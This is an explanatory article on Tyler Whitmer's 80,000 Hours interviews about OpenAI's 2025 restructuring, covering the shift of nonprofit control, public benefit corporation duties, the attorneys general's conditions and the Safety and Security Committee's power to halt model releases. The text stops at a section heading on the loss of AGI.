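# Tyler Whitmer on the 80,000 Hours podcast about OpenAI's restructuring

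## Who is Tyler Whitmer, and how was OpenAI set up?

Tyler Whitmer is a litigator who campaigned in 2025 against OpenAI's plan to free its business from the charity that controlled it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as that charity in 2015 and added a business in 2019 to raise money from investors. The charity's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI (2024) defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The dispute was about whether decisions about such a system would be made by the charity's directors, who are legally obliged to serve the public, or by the directors of a company with shareholders to satisfy.

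Whitmer discussed the dispute twice with Rob Wiblin, host of the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on using their careers to tackle pressing world problems. They recorded 80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)* on 13 May 2025, eight days after OpenAI announced that the charity would "retain control" of the business, and the episode came out on 15 May. They spoke again on 4 November, a week after OpenAI announced that it had restructured on terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That conversation came out on 11 November as 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, subtitled "The nonprofit refuses to die". There seems to be no later interview, though a clip from the November one reappeared in 80,000 Hours' *2025 Highlight-o-thon* (2025).

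### Whitmer's background and standpoint

Whitmer was for years a partner at Quinn Emanuel, a large trial law firm. *Tyler G. Whitmer (Los Angeles, CA)*, on the legal news site Law360, lists securities and antitrust suits among his cases. In 2024 he founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that uses legal advocacy to make new technology safer. Its work includes running a fund that pays the legal costs of people who blow the whistle on unsafe AI. AIWI's *LASST* describes the fund for potential applicants.

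LASST spent much of its first year on OpenAI. Whitmer co-wrote Not for Private Gain (2025), an April open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings. Lawyers, AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees signed it, asking Bonta and Jennings to stop the restructuring. The same coalition then wrote a shorter follow-up, published on the day of the May episode, and later Not for Private Gain's *November Update*, an assessment of the final deal. Whitmer goes through the update with Wiblin in the second conversation.

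Whitmer speaks as an advocate, and Wiblin isn't neutral either. In May Wiblin called OpenAI's original plan "an enormous swindle of the public interest". Nobody from OpenAI takes part in either episode. Many of the longer arguments in the May episode are Wiblin's paraphrases of the coalition's letter, and Whitmer agrees with them, making small corrections. Whitmer is open about having a side, and in November described a view of OpenAI that was "probably more cynical" than the conversation had been. Whitmer also takes seriously the possibility that AI will transform the world quickly, which makes any loss of public control over AGI look worse.

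Whitmer's legal expertise also has limits. "I'm not a corporate lawyer. I'm not the deal guy," he told Wiblin in May, when they discussed how far a company's founding documents can put a public mission ahead of profit. That question of corporate law is important in this dispute. His experience as a litigator is more useful for judging who can sue whom, how long a case takes and how likely it is to succeed.

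### The charity of 2015

In 2015 the leading AI laboratory was DeepMind, which Google owned. According to the coalition's letter, OpenAI's founders Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman believed that a company answerable to shareholders should not build what might become the most powerful technology in history. That year, Altman suggested assembling a team whose technology would belong "to the world via some sort of nonprofit" and whose members would receive startup-like pay if the project worked. When OpenAI launched, its founders described its research as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

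OpenAI says donors gave it $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, while Not for Private Gain puts the figure at $130.5 million. Google's cloud division also donated at least $50 million in computing credits.

The legal form mattered because it determined whom OpenAI's directors had to serve. Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legally enforceable duty to act for someone else. Directors of an ordinary company owe it to the shareholders, while a charity's directors owe it to the people the charity exists to serve, which for OpenAI means everyone. Humanity cannot easily take a board to court, and a charity has no shareholders who might do so. American states therefore rely on their attorneys general to police charities, and they can sue directors for straying from the charity's purpose. Two attorneys general oversee OpenAI because it is a Delaware corporation with its charitable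 assets in California.

Whitmer and Wiblin usually call the charity "the nonprofit". Its legal name was OpenAI, Inc. until October 2025, when it became the OpenAI Foundation, as OpenAI's *Our structure* records.

### The Charter of 2018

Three years after its founding, the nonprofit adopted a short statement of principles called the Charter, which has four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. In the Charter, OpenAI wrote, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit.

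The best-known passage, the stop-and-assist commitment, comes under long-term safety. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development might turn into a race with no time for precautions. So it committed to stop competing with another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

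In the May episode as first released, Wiblin mistakenly said that the business had created the Charter and could perhaps change it easily. He then recorded a correction over the passage. The nonprofit established the Charter, and only the nonprofit can change it. So the business could not quietly drop stop-and-assist when it became inconvenient, although the nonprofit's board could.

Whitmer said the Charter by itself is just "a thing on OpenAI's website". It gained some legal force because OpenAI wrote it into the rules of the business that came next.

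### The business of 2019

By 2019 OpenAI had decided that donations would not be enough. It estimated that building AGI would cost something like $10 billion, mostly for computing power and staff. The nonprofit therefore created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. OpenAI announced it as OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. By the time of the dispute the business was a limited liability company, and Whitmer and Wiblin call it "the LLC".

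An LLC's owners set its internal rules in a contract, the operating agreement, which can even change the duties of its managers. OpenAI used that freedom to bind the business to the mission. The nonprofit managed the LLC, so it could directly order the business not to release a model that looked unsafe. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold such stakes, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

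OpenAI also capped what investors could earn. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. How the caps changed over the years is not fully public, and Whitmer acknowledged in November that this makes it hard to value what the nonprofit eventually gave up. The caps were meant to ensure that if AGI turned out to be as lucrative as OpenAI expected, nearly all of the money would belong to a charity.

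The nonprofit was also meant to govern AGI itself. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, it became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising technology *short of* AGI. Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and that it would refuse if a licence went against the mission. Microsoft's contract gave it no rights to AGI, and Whitmer says the cut-off would come when OpenAI announced that it had reached AGI. Altman listed this among the company's safeguards in testimony to Congress in May 2023: "AGI technologies are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern." Control of AGI would have given the nonprofit choices that a profit cap alone would not. It could have subsidised access to AGI, for example, or handed it over to a public body, as the coalition's letter points out.

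The operating agreement was private, and when Whitmer and Wiblin spoke in May, outsiders knew its contents mainly from OpenAI's own descriptions. Whitmer's account of what the public stood to lose is therefore based largely on what OpenAI had chosen to publish.

### The charitable purpose

Every Delaware corporation has a certificate of incorporation, which sets out what the corporation is for and binds its directors. The nonprofit's certificate is public, and Wiblin read out the relevant part of the 2020 certificate in the November episode. The nonprofit's specific purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by doing or funding AI research. Its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes, and none of its income or assets may benefit any director, officer or other private person.

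OpenAI's purpose is to make AGI go well for everyone, and building AGI is only one way of pursuing that. Brockman once made the same point when he said, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." Whitmer relies heavily on this distinction. If the purpose were to get to AGI first, almost any change that brought in more capital would serve it. Instead, the directors have to show that giving up control would help AGI go well for everyone.

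Whitmer usually gives the mission as ensuring that AGI "is safe and benefits all of humanity", but the word "safe" does not appear in the certificate's statement of specific purpose. Under the next sentence of the certificate, the nonprofit *may* support efforts to develop the technology safely. This permission is weaker than a duty, though the difference is probably small in practice, since it is hard to see how a dangerous AGI could benefit all of humanity. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, tracked OpenAI's wording year by year and found that the 2024 version no longer mentioned safety.

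### The plans of December 2024 and May 2025

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to undo much of the 2019 arrangement. It again argued that it needed capital, writing that rivals were spending hundreds of billions of dollars and that investors at that scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The LLC would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others the company affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The PBC would issue ordinary shares, and its public benefit would be OpenAI's mission.

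The nonprofit would have a very different role. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hold shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work "in sectors such as health care, education, and science". OpenAI argued that this would make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history, whereas the existing structure did not let it "easily do more than control the for-profit".

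Whitmer said in November that the nonprofit would have been "a minority shareholder, not a controlling shareholder". OpenAI had not used the word "minority" or said how large the holding would be, but Whitmer's reading is the natural one if the PBC was to control the business and the nonprofit was to hold shares and make grants. Whitmer noticed that the list of good causes left out AI safety, and feared that the missions of both bodies would change dramatically. That is a fair description of the nonprofit's new work but less fair to the plan for the PBC, which would have kept the old mission as its stated public benefit, though it would have had to weigh that mission against shareholders' returns.

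Either attorney general could go to court to stop the plan, and Jennings had already told a court that she had the power to do so. In Whitmer's view, OpenAI did not need their approval in advance. But a deal of this size was unlikely to close while they could still sue to stop it, so in practice OpenAI had to negotiate.

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced a revised plan under which the business would "continue to be overseen and controlled" by the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2025). Bret Taylor, the nonprofit's board chair, attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the offices of both attorneys general. Fortune (2025) carried a report that OpenAI was "reversing course". But much of the December plan remained. The LLC would still become a PBC with the same mission as the nonprofit, and the nonprofit would become a large shareholder in it. "A normal capital structure where everyone has stock"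 would replace the profit caps. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but no longer did in a world with many.

The announcement did not specify what "control" would consist of, and Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* raised that question the same day. Whitmer suspected the control might amount to very little. OpenAI later gave some detail, which Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* quotes. The nonprofit's board would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale of the company or a change to its mission.

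## Why did Whitmer doubt that the nonprofit would keep control?

OpenAI had promised "control" without defining it, so Whitmer's coalition worked out what the word would mean under ordinary Delaware law if OpenAI added no special terms. Not For Private Gain (2025), the follow-up letter to the two attorneys general, explains that the nonprofit would help choose who ran the business but would no longer run it.

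### An unsafe model, before and after

Whitmer gives the example of a model that looks unsafe and is about to be released. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit managed the LLC through a company it wholly owned, so the nonprofit's board could simply order the LLC to stop the release. The LLC's operating agreement also put the mission before profit.

A shareholder in a PBC has no such power, even with most of the votes. It elects the directors, who make the decisions. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that the nonprofit had its "hand on the lever" but would in future only choose who held it. The coalition cited a 2005 decision in which the Delaware Supreme Court described shareholders' control as "often latent and indirect in form". To stop the release, the nonprofit would have to persuade the PBC's directors or replace them. It could not dismiss the chief executive either, because by default that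 power belongs to the PBC's board.

When Whitmer and Wiblin recorded the May episode, it was unclear whether the nonprofit could even remove directors. Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI had not decided. But an OpenAI spokesperson said the nonprofit could, according to *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025). OpenAI's outside lawyers confirmed this to Bonta in a letter dated 15 May, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

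That answer weakens part of Whitmer's argument. A shareholder who can dismiss the whole board at any time, for any reason, could probably do so within days, and directors who know this are likely to listen to a warning. The more serious problem is what duties the replacement directors would have and to whom they would owe them.

### What a PBC's directors must do

The duty to balance comes from a statute, Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. Even if OpenAI copied the nonprofit's mission into the PBC's certificate word for word, the directors, no matter who appointed them, would still have to balance it against the interests of shareholders and of other people the company affects.

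Firing the PBC's directors might not help. If the board approved an unsafe model because the profits were large, the nonprofit could replace the board. But the coalition pointed out that the new directors "would face the same set of circumstances" and might have to make the same choice. Wiblin added that if they followed the nonprofit's mission instead, investors could sue them.

80,000 Hours' introduction to the episode goes too far in saying that PBC directors, by default, "cannot legally prioritise public interest over profits". Under the statute, a director who makes such a trade-off has met the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If directors studied the safety tests, had no conflict of interest and postponed a model's release, investors would find it very hard to win a case against them. Directors must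 also balance the interests of people the model might harm.

But the same protection covers directors who study the same tests and release the model anyway. Whitmer and Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who has written a book about PBCs, put the point more accurately in their June article for Tech Policy Press. They wrote that Delaware law "permits a PBC's board to choose profit over purpose". The nonprofit's appointees could put the mission first in a case like this one, but they would no longer have to.

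Legal scholars writing after the restructuring disagree about how much this matters. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presents the view that a PBC's duties do not constrain the nonprofit's appointees, since those duties allow directors to put the mission ahead of profits. Goldblatt, in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, says the PBC's legal protection shields a drift towards profit at OpenAI. Delaware designed the PBC for businesses that wanted room to sacrifice some profit for a cause, whereas OpenAI started with the cause. Both readings fit the statute, which leaves a great deal to the character of the board members.

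### Who could take the directors to court?

The attorneys general supervise charities, but a PBC isn't a charity. Whitmer said they would have no authority over the PBC's conduct unless it broke the criminal law. That understates their powers, because attorneys general also enforce consumer protection and other civil laws against ordinary companies, though those laws wouldn't let them enforce OpenAI's mission. They could still give orders to the nonprofit, but Whitmer and Dorff warned that they might be "commanding a body that lacks the power to execute their judgment".

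Enforcing the mission inside the PBC would be up to its shareholders. The statute gives no claim to the public, which is supposed to benefit, and only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue over the balancing duty. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. The nonprofit would easily qualify, but most other shareholders of that size would have invested to make money. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who co-wrote the letter, asked on the Lawfare podcast how often shareholders would sue a company for favouring them too much (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI's Latest Corporate Governance Pivot*, 2025).

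Anyone who did sue would face the business judgment rule, under which Delaware courts defer to directors' decisions. Broadly, a judge asks whether the directors informed themselves and acted honestly and without a conflict of interest, not whether they chose well. Under the PBC statute, unless the certificate provides otherwise, directors without a conflict of interest do not act disloyally or in bad faith merely by failing to balance competing interests properly. This makes it easier for a company to exempt them from paying damages.

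As evidence that such suits are hopeless, Whitmer said that nobody had won one in any published decision since Delaware created the PBC in 2013.

There still seems to be little case law on the duties of PBC directors. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the first Delaware decision came on 29 July 2026. The company in that case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, had raised money from two existing investors on terms that could increase their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal, but the judge dismissed the case, relying on the statute's protection for informed and disinterested directors. Weil, another law firm, also describes the case law as scarce in *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*.

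The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* complained mainly about money, in particular that the directors had not properly checked whether better terms were available elsewhere. So the decision does not settle how a court would treat a shareholder who said that a PBC had neglected its mission. The lack of earlier victories does not settle this either, since hardly anyone has had a reason to bring such a case. The ruling does make it less likely that investors could successfully sue directors for putting safety first, as in Wiblin's scenario. The judge held that even when selling control of a PBC, directors need not seek only the best value for shareholders, as directors of an ordinary company would have to.

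Whitmer also objected that even a successful lawsuit could come too late. A shareholder usually sues after the event, and the case can take years. A court can order a company to pay for selling something too cheaply, but money may not repair the damage from releasing a dangerous model. In that case, Whitmer said, the power to sue afterwards "may be totally useless". He wanted a "front-end filter", meaning someone who could stop the release beforehand.

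Courts can sometimes block an action in advance, but a shareholder would have to hear about the release in time and then persuade a judge to overrule the directors. The LLC's manager also had to hear about it in time, but did not need a judge. A lawsuit by an attorney general against the nonprofit would be slow too. The threat of one was useful mainly because it gave the nonprofit's directors a reason to use their own power early.

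### Why the attorneys general could bargain

The attorneys general had the most power before the restructuring. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware News, 2025). Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, more than two months before OpenAI published its plan. California has more detailed charity statutes, which Whitmer thought would also help Bonta insist on a fair price for whatever the nonprofit gave up.

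The nonprofit's board made the decision to restructure, so its directors had to show that the new structure would serve the mission, and the attorneys general could sue them if it did not. In Whitmer's view, this duty gave the attorneys general a veto in practice, though not in law. Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, made a similar point about timing in 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, recorded the day after OpenAI's announcement. She said that once the deal closed, the attorneys general could influence the business only through the nonprofit.

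Whitmer doubted that the state attorneys general could make OpenAI publish the LLC's operating agreement, though he thought OpenAI had a moral duty to do so. Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, questioned whether attorneys general were the right overseers. He thought they lacked the resources and political will to hold large companies to account, and that Congress should charter the leading AI companies instead. Whitmer considered the attorneys general well resourced and saw OpenAI's retreat in May as a sign that their pressure worked.

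### What the coalition asked for

The first of the coalition's two requests was that the PBC's certificate of incorporation give directors and officers a primary fiduciary duty to the mission and the Charter, and explicitly put shareholders' interests below it. The coalition wanted this wording to be at least as strong as in the LLC's operating agreement. Whitmer also wanted the certificate to include the stop-and-assist commitment, so that no investor could later claim not to have known about it.

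Delaware law may not allow all of this. A certificate can contain almost any rule about how a company is run, as long as the rule is not "contrary to the laws of this State". But the PBC statute requires directors to balance the mission with shareholders' interests, so an instruction to ignore shareholders whenever the mission is at stake might conflict with it. Whitmer, speaking outside his speciality, was more cautious in the interview than the coalition had been in the letter. He accepted that there "would have to be some balancing" and suggested "a really heavy thumb on the scale" for the mission, especially in decisions about the safety of a frontier model. Even then, he said, shareholders could challenge the rule in court. The October 2025 deal did give the mission priority in safety and security decisions, as the coalition acknowledged in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's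 Restructuring* (2025).

Second, the coalition asked for someone who could enforce the duty, and it suggested two ways to arrange this. One was to give the nonprofit at least the powers it had over the LLC, including the power to fire the PBC's directors and executives, and to protect those powers from later amendment or dilution. The attorneys general could then continue to supervise the business through the nonprofit.

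The alternative was an outside enforcer written into the certificate. Whitmer said it would need to be independent of OpenAI, free of financial conflicts, committed to the public interest and rich enough to take on one of the world's biggest companies. He and Dorff later suggested a commission of AI experts. Wiblin doubted that any private body could match the attorneys general. Whitmer shared the concern and thought the simplest solution was to preserve the existing oversight.

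### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's letter to Bonta of 15 May answered a petition from a different group, a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, but it addressed much of what worried Whitmer. OpenAI's lawyers set out the nonprofit's powers to remove directors and veto major changes. They also acknowledged that the PBC's directors would have to balance the three interests in the statute, and presented this as an advantage because it would provide "accountability to investors and other stakeholders".

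They argued for the change because the old structure was deterring investment. It did not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", they wrote, and many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds. Those who did invest had made their money conditional on a restructuring. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google $75 billion. If OpenAI fell behind, companies with no charitable mission might end up controlling AGI.

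Garrison Lovely, the journalist who obtained the letter, noted in Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* that Bloomberg had described OpenAI's October 2024 round as oversubscribed. Both claims could be true, because a round can be oversubscribed even after many investors have said no. Lovely also reported that SoftBank seemed untroubled by the revised plan. SoftBank could take back $10 billion of a $30 billion investment if the restructuring failed, but its finance chief said that "nothing has really changed". SoftBank may have cared mainly about getting ordinary shares, but the remark fits Whitmer's view that the May concession was small.

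Whitmer accepted that OpenAI probably needed a lot of money and did not object to investors making a profit. The lawyers' argument does not explain why ordinary shares required a weaker duty to the mission. Chan Loui thought OpenAI could simplify the financial side and still leave the nonprofit in charge of how the technology was developed. The coalition also saw this as a possible way forward. Whitmer told Lovely he was glad that the nonprofit could hire and fire directors, but called this "a far cry from the direct control of the LLC".

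### How much do the defaults matter?

Whitmer was describing what would happen if OpenAI used a standard PBC, which, as he said repeatedly, it did not have to do. He also conceded that a PBC could be better than the LLC in one respect, because its certificate would be public, whereas the LLC's agreement was secret. He said the Charter would have "a little bit more legal teeth" than before if OpenAI wrote it into the certificate.

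Chan Loui was more hopeful than Whitmer about what good drafting could achieve. The nonprofit could hold a minority of the shares but have extra votes or a contractual right to veto particular decisions. Investors had already accepted unusual limits in the LLC, and she saw no reason they couldn't accept limits in a PBC if OpenAI set them out clearly at the start. Such a veto would address the example of the unsafe model, because the nonprofit could block the release without replacing anyone.

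Gad Weiss, a fellow in law and business at New York University, went further in his discussion with Hedley on the Lawfare podcast. He said that "defaults don't matter much" in privately held companies, because investors and founders negotiate their own arrangements. He also argued that OpenAI depends so heavily on Altman and its investors that they will have some control regardless of its formal governance terms. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board used its authority to fire Altman, then took him back when employees and outside partners revolted.

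This is a good objection, because Whitmer compares the nonprofit's full legal power over the LLC with the power it would probably have in practice over a PBC. The nonprofit had already struggled to use its legal power over the LLC. Weiss also doubted that investors wanted OpenAI to abandon its mission, since being careful about safety is often good business.

Hedley replied that the interests of investors and the public often overlap, and that the legal duty exists for when they don't. He gave the example of a company that wants to release a model next week, before raising more money, although its safety testers need another two months. He wanted a board that could tell the investors to wait and had a legal duty to do so.

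## What did the attorneys general obtain, and was it a good deal?

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The LLC became a PBC named OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit kept some control over it and about a quarter of its shares. Bonta and Jennings had each agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI lists Bonta's conditions, and Jennings set out nearly identical ones in a statement of non-objection.

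The table compares the outcome with both the LLC and the December 2024 plan. "Mission primacy" means a legal rule that the charitable mission comes before profit when the two conflict. The entries largely follow a longer comparison by Not For Private Gain.

| | The LLC, 2019–2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission primacy | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
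| Nonprofit's control | Direct management | Only a minority shareholder's vote | Appoints and can remove directors; can halt a model's release |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Whole business, through the nonprofit | Very little | The nonprofit's remaining powers, plus the agreements |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No mention | The PBC can sell it; Microsoft has rights until 2032 |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2% in 2023, according to press reports, plus all profits above the caps | About $30 billion (9–19%), according to press reports | 26%, or about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

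Not all of the "20 serious requirements" that 80,000 Hours counted in the deal are serious. One restates duties that the nonprofit's directors already had under Delaware law, and another keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California. The memorandum does not set the size of the nonprofit's stake or mention the $25 billion that OpenAI promised to spend on health and on "AI resilience", meaning technical work to help society cope with AI.

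80,000 Hours also went too far in describing the Charter, with its stop-and-assist commitment, as still "binding". The memorandum only requires the PBC to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to pursue the mission. As the coalition pointed out, the commitment would legally bind the company only if it were in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. But a lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", so the attorneys general may well judge OpenAI by it, which Whitmer thought was the next best thing to a legally binding commitment.

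### When only the mission counts

In Whitmer's view, the most important concession was a rule that the PBC's directors must "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues, and not shareholders' financial interests. Both states made this a condition, and the coalition says the rule is in Article III of the PBC's certificate. On all other matters, as The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* also explains, the directors have the ordinary duty to balance shareholders' interests with others. The coalition regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

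Neither state defined "safety and security" precisely. But the rule covers everything that members of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) do in that role, so Whitmer saw "at least an argument" that the committee can decide its own remit. An assertive committee could use that argument to claim broad authority.

It is unclear whether a certificate can override the statutory duty to balance, and the same doubt applies to the coalition's own request. The memorandum relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, under which a board manages the company unless the law or the certificate provides otherwise. But where the rules for PBCs differ from general corporate law, Delaware applies the PBC rules.

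If the directors follow the rule, this uncertainty probably won't matter much. An investor who sued them for putting safety first would have a weak case anyway, and would have bought shares in a company whose public certificate required it. The uncertainty matters more if the directors ignore the rule, because they could argue that the statute obliged them to consider profits as well.

### The committee that can stop a release

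The SSC can order OpenAI to reduce a model's risks and can stop its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This is close to the "front-end filter" that Whitmer had asked for in May. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and the PBC must sign a contract giving it an "effective approval right" over safety and security matters. The contract gives the SSC a second legal basis for its power if a court struck down the rule in the certificate.

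The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) already had the power to halt releases, and the attorneys general preserved it. The memorandum refers to authority that the SSC "has and will continue to have" under a board resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. Wiblin guessed that the committee could also stop OpenAI from training a dangerous model. The memorandum gives some support for this, since the SSC oversees safety in "model development" as well as deployment, but it explicitly mentions only halting releases.

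In November 2025 the SSC had four members:

- Zico Kolter, the chair, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University
- Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general with a background in cybersecurity
- Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive

Whitmer was glad that Altman was no longer on the committee, since it is largely a check on his power. He thought it reasonable to call the members "quite a good" team. But he worried that four part-time volunteers with other jobs would have to oversee a huge and fast-growing company, and might have to block a product worth billions of dollars despite pressure from the PBC and Microsoft. He said leaving them without staff would be "a big failure mode".

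The committee can get help under the agreements, which require the PBC to give the nonprofit the staff, models and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. Whitmer hadn't seen the contract that would set this out and was cautious about what it would contain. The memorandum is stronger than he suggested, because the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement between the two sides about what the nonprofit needs. So a lack of resources would be a poor excuse for inaction, at least if the board was willing to insist.

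### Who controls the PBC's board?

The nonprofit holds a special class of PBC shares, called Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and a right to remove them. The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission or sell the company. These rights do not depend on the size of the nonprofit's financial stake. Bracy (2026) explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the nonprofit could sell its entire 26% and still control the board. However, the memorandum leaves the nonprofit's board free to give up the Class N shares. The attorneys general would get 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consented to a change of control, but they have no veto and would have to go to court to stop the change.

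The investors can remove directors too, under a rule in the PBC's certificate. Removal takes two-thirds of the shareholders' votes, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, or two directors a year on the PBC's initial board of seven. The limit prevents investors from firing the nonprofit's appointees as fast as it can appoint them, a scenario Wiblin raised, and the nonprofit would choose the replacements.

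The vote would also be hard to win. Removal would require 66.7% of the votes, so if the nonprofit voted its 26% against, about 90% of the remaining 74% would have to be in favor. Microsoft held roughly 27% when the deal closed, according to OpenAI, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. If Microsoft joined the nonprofit in voting against removal, the vote would fail. Whitmer guessed that Microsoft helped negotiate the rule.

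This calculation is correct only if all ordinary shares count, as Whitmer and the coalition both assume. The memorandum doesn't confirm this. It never mentions the two-thirds rule, and it refers separately to shares "entitled to vote on the election of directors", which suggests that some shares don't carry that vote. The nonprofit would also have less protection if it sold shares to fund its philanthropy or if the PBC issued new ones. With a 15% stake, it would lose the vote if holders of about 78% of the other shares opposed it.

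Whitmer thought the investors' power "shouldn't be a headline". The overlap between the two boards is a bigger problem. In November 2025, all eight of the nonprofit's directors except Kolter were also directors of the PBC. OpenAI said this would "avoid fragmented governance". The attorneys general required only that one more director serve exclusively on the nonprofit's board within a year. Whitmer would have preferred to have about two people on both boards and everyone else on just one.

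The overlap is least troubling for safety decisions, because on both boards the directors must consider only the mission. On everything else they owe different duties to the two organisations, and would have to supervise themselves. The coalition warned that if the directors were loyal mainly to the PBC, the nonprofit's power to hire and fire them would be "effectively meaningless". It would then mostly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such powers to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk, so this concession may have suited OpenAI as well. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the nonprofit's directors as people who "largely defer to Altman".

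Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, which excludes employees and anyone with an interest that "could compromise their judgment". But the PBC's board decides who meets that standard. Wiblin pointed out that Taylor runs an AI start-up that relies on models from OpenAI and others, that one of D'Angelo's companies is a major OpenAI customer, and that another director, Adebayo Ogunlesi, has large investments in energy, which AI companies need a lot of. Whitmer thought the attorneys general had probably treated these as ordinary conflicts, which directors can manage by disclosing them and sitting out certain votes. He didn't think that was enough for a company like OpenAI.

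### What is the nonprofit's stake worth?

The nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the deal. The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or about 16.6% a year. The warrant would yield few shares just above that threshold and more as the price rose further.

The warrant replaces some of what the nonprofit lost when OpenAI abolished the profit caps, since both would pay out if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable. How much it replaces depends on terms that OpenAI had not disclosed when Whitmer spoke in November. He said the warrant might come close to matching the original caps or might be "a total fig leaf". He was somewhat reassured that Jennings had hired her own financial adviser, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*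 (2025) names as the investment bank Moelis.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) has since reported that the nonprofit held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to OpenAI shares at the end of 2025. Those rights are probably the warrant, the only such right that OpenAI has described. If so, the warrant adds about 19% to the value of the stake, which is a substantial amount. But the $26.8 billion is an estimate, and it doesn't show how many shares the nonprofit would receive at a given price.

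It also does not show that the nonprofit got a fair price. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that most of OpenAI's future profits had belonged to the nonprofit and puts the loss at more than $250 billion. That figure depends on how much OpenAI will eventually earn and on where the profit caps stood in 2025. Whitmer was more cautious because he did not know where the caps stood.

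The coalition also feared that the warrant would give the nonprofit a reason to prefer fast growth, because the nonprofit gains if the share price rises tenfold. That might influence the SSC when it decides whether to release a model. The coalition described the trigger as a rise "within 15 years", but OpenAI says the warrant depends on the share price when it expires, after 15 years. Delaying a model by three months in 2026 would probably make little difference to the share price in 2040. The warrant does give the nonprofit a reason to want a very large and profitable company, but so does the 26% stake, which is worth much more and gains value with any rise in the share price.

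### The loss of AGI

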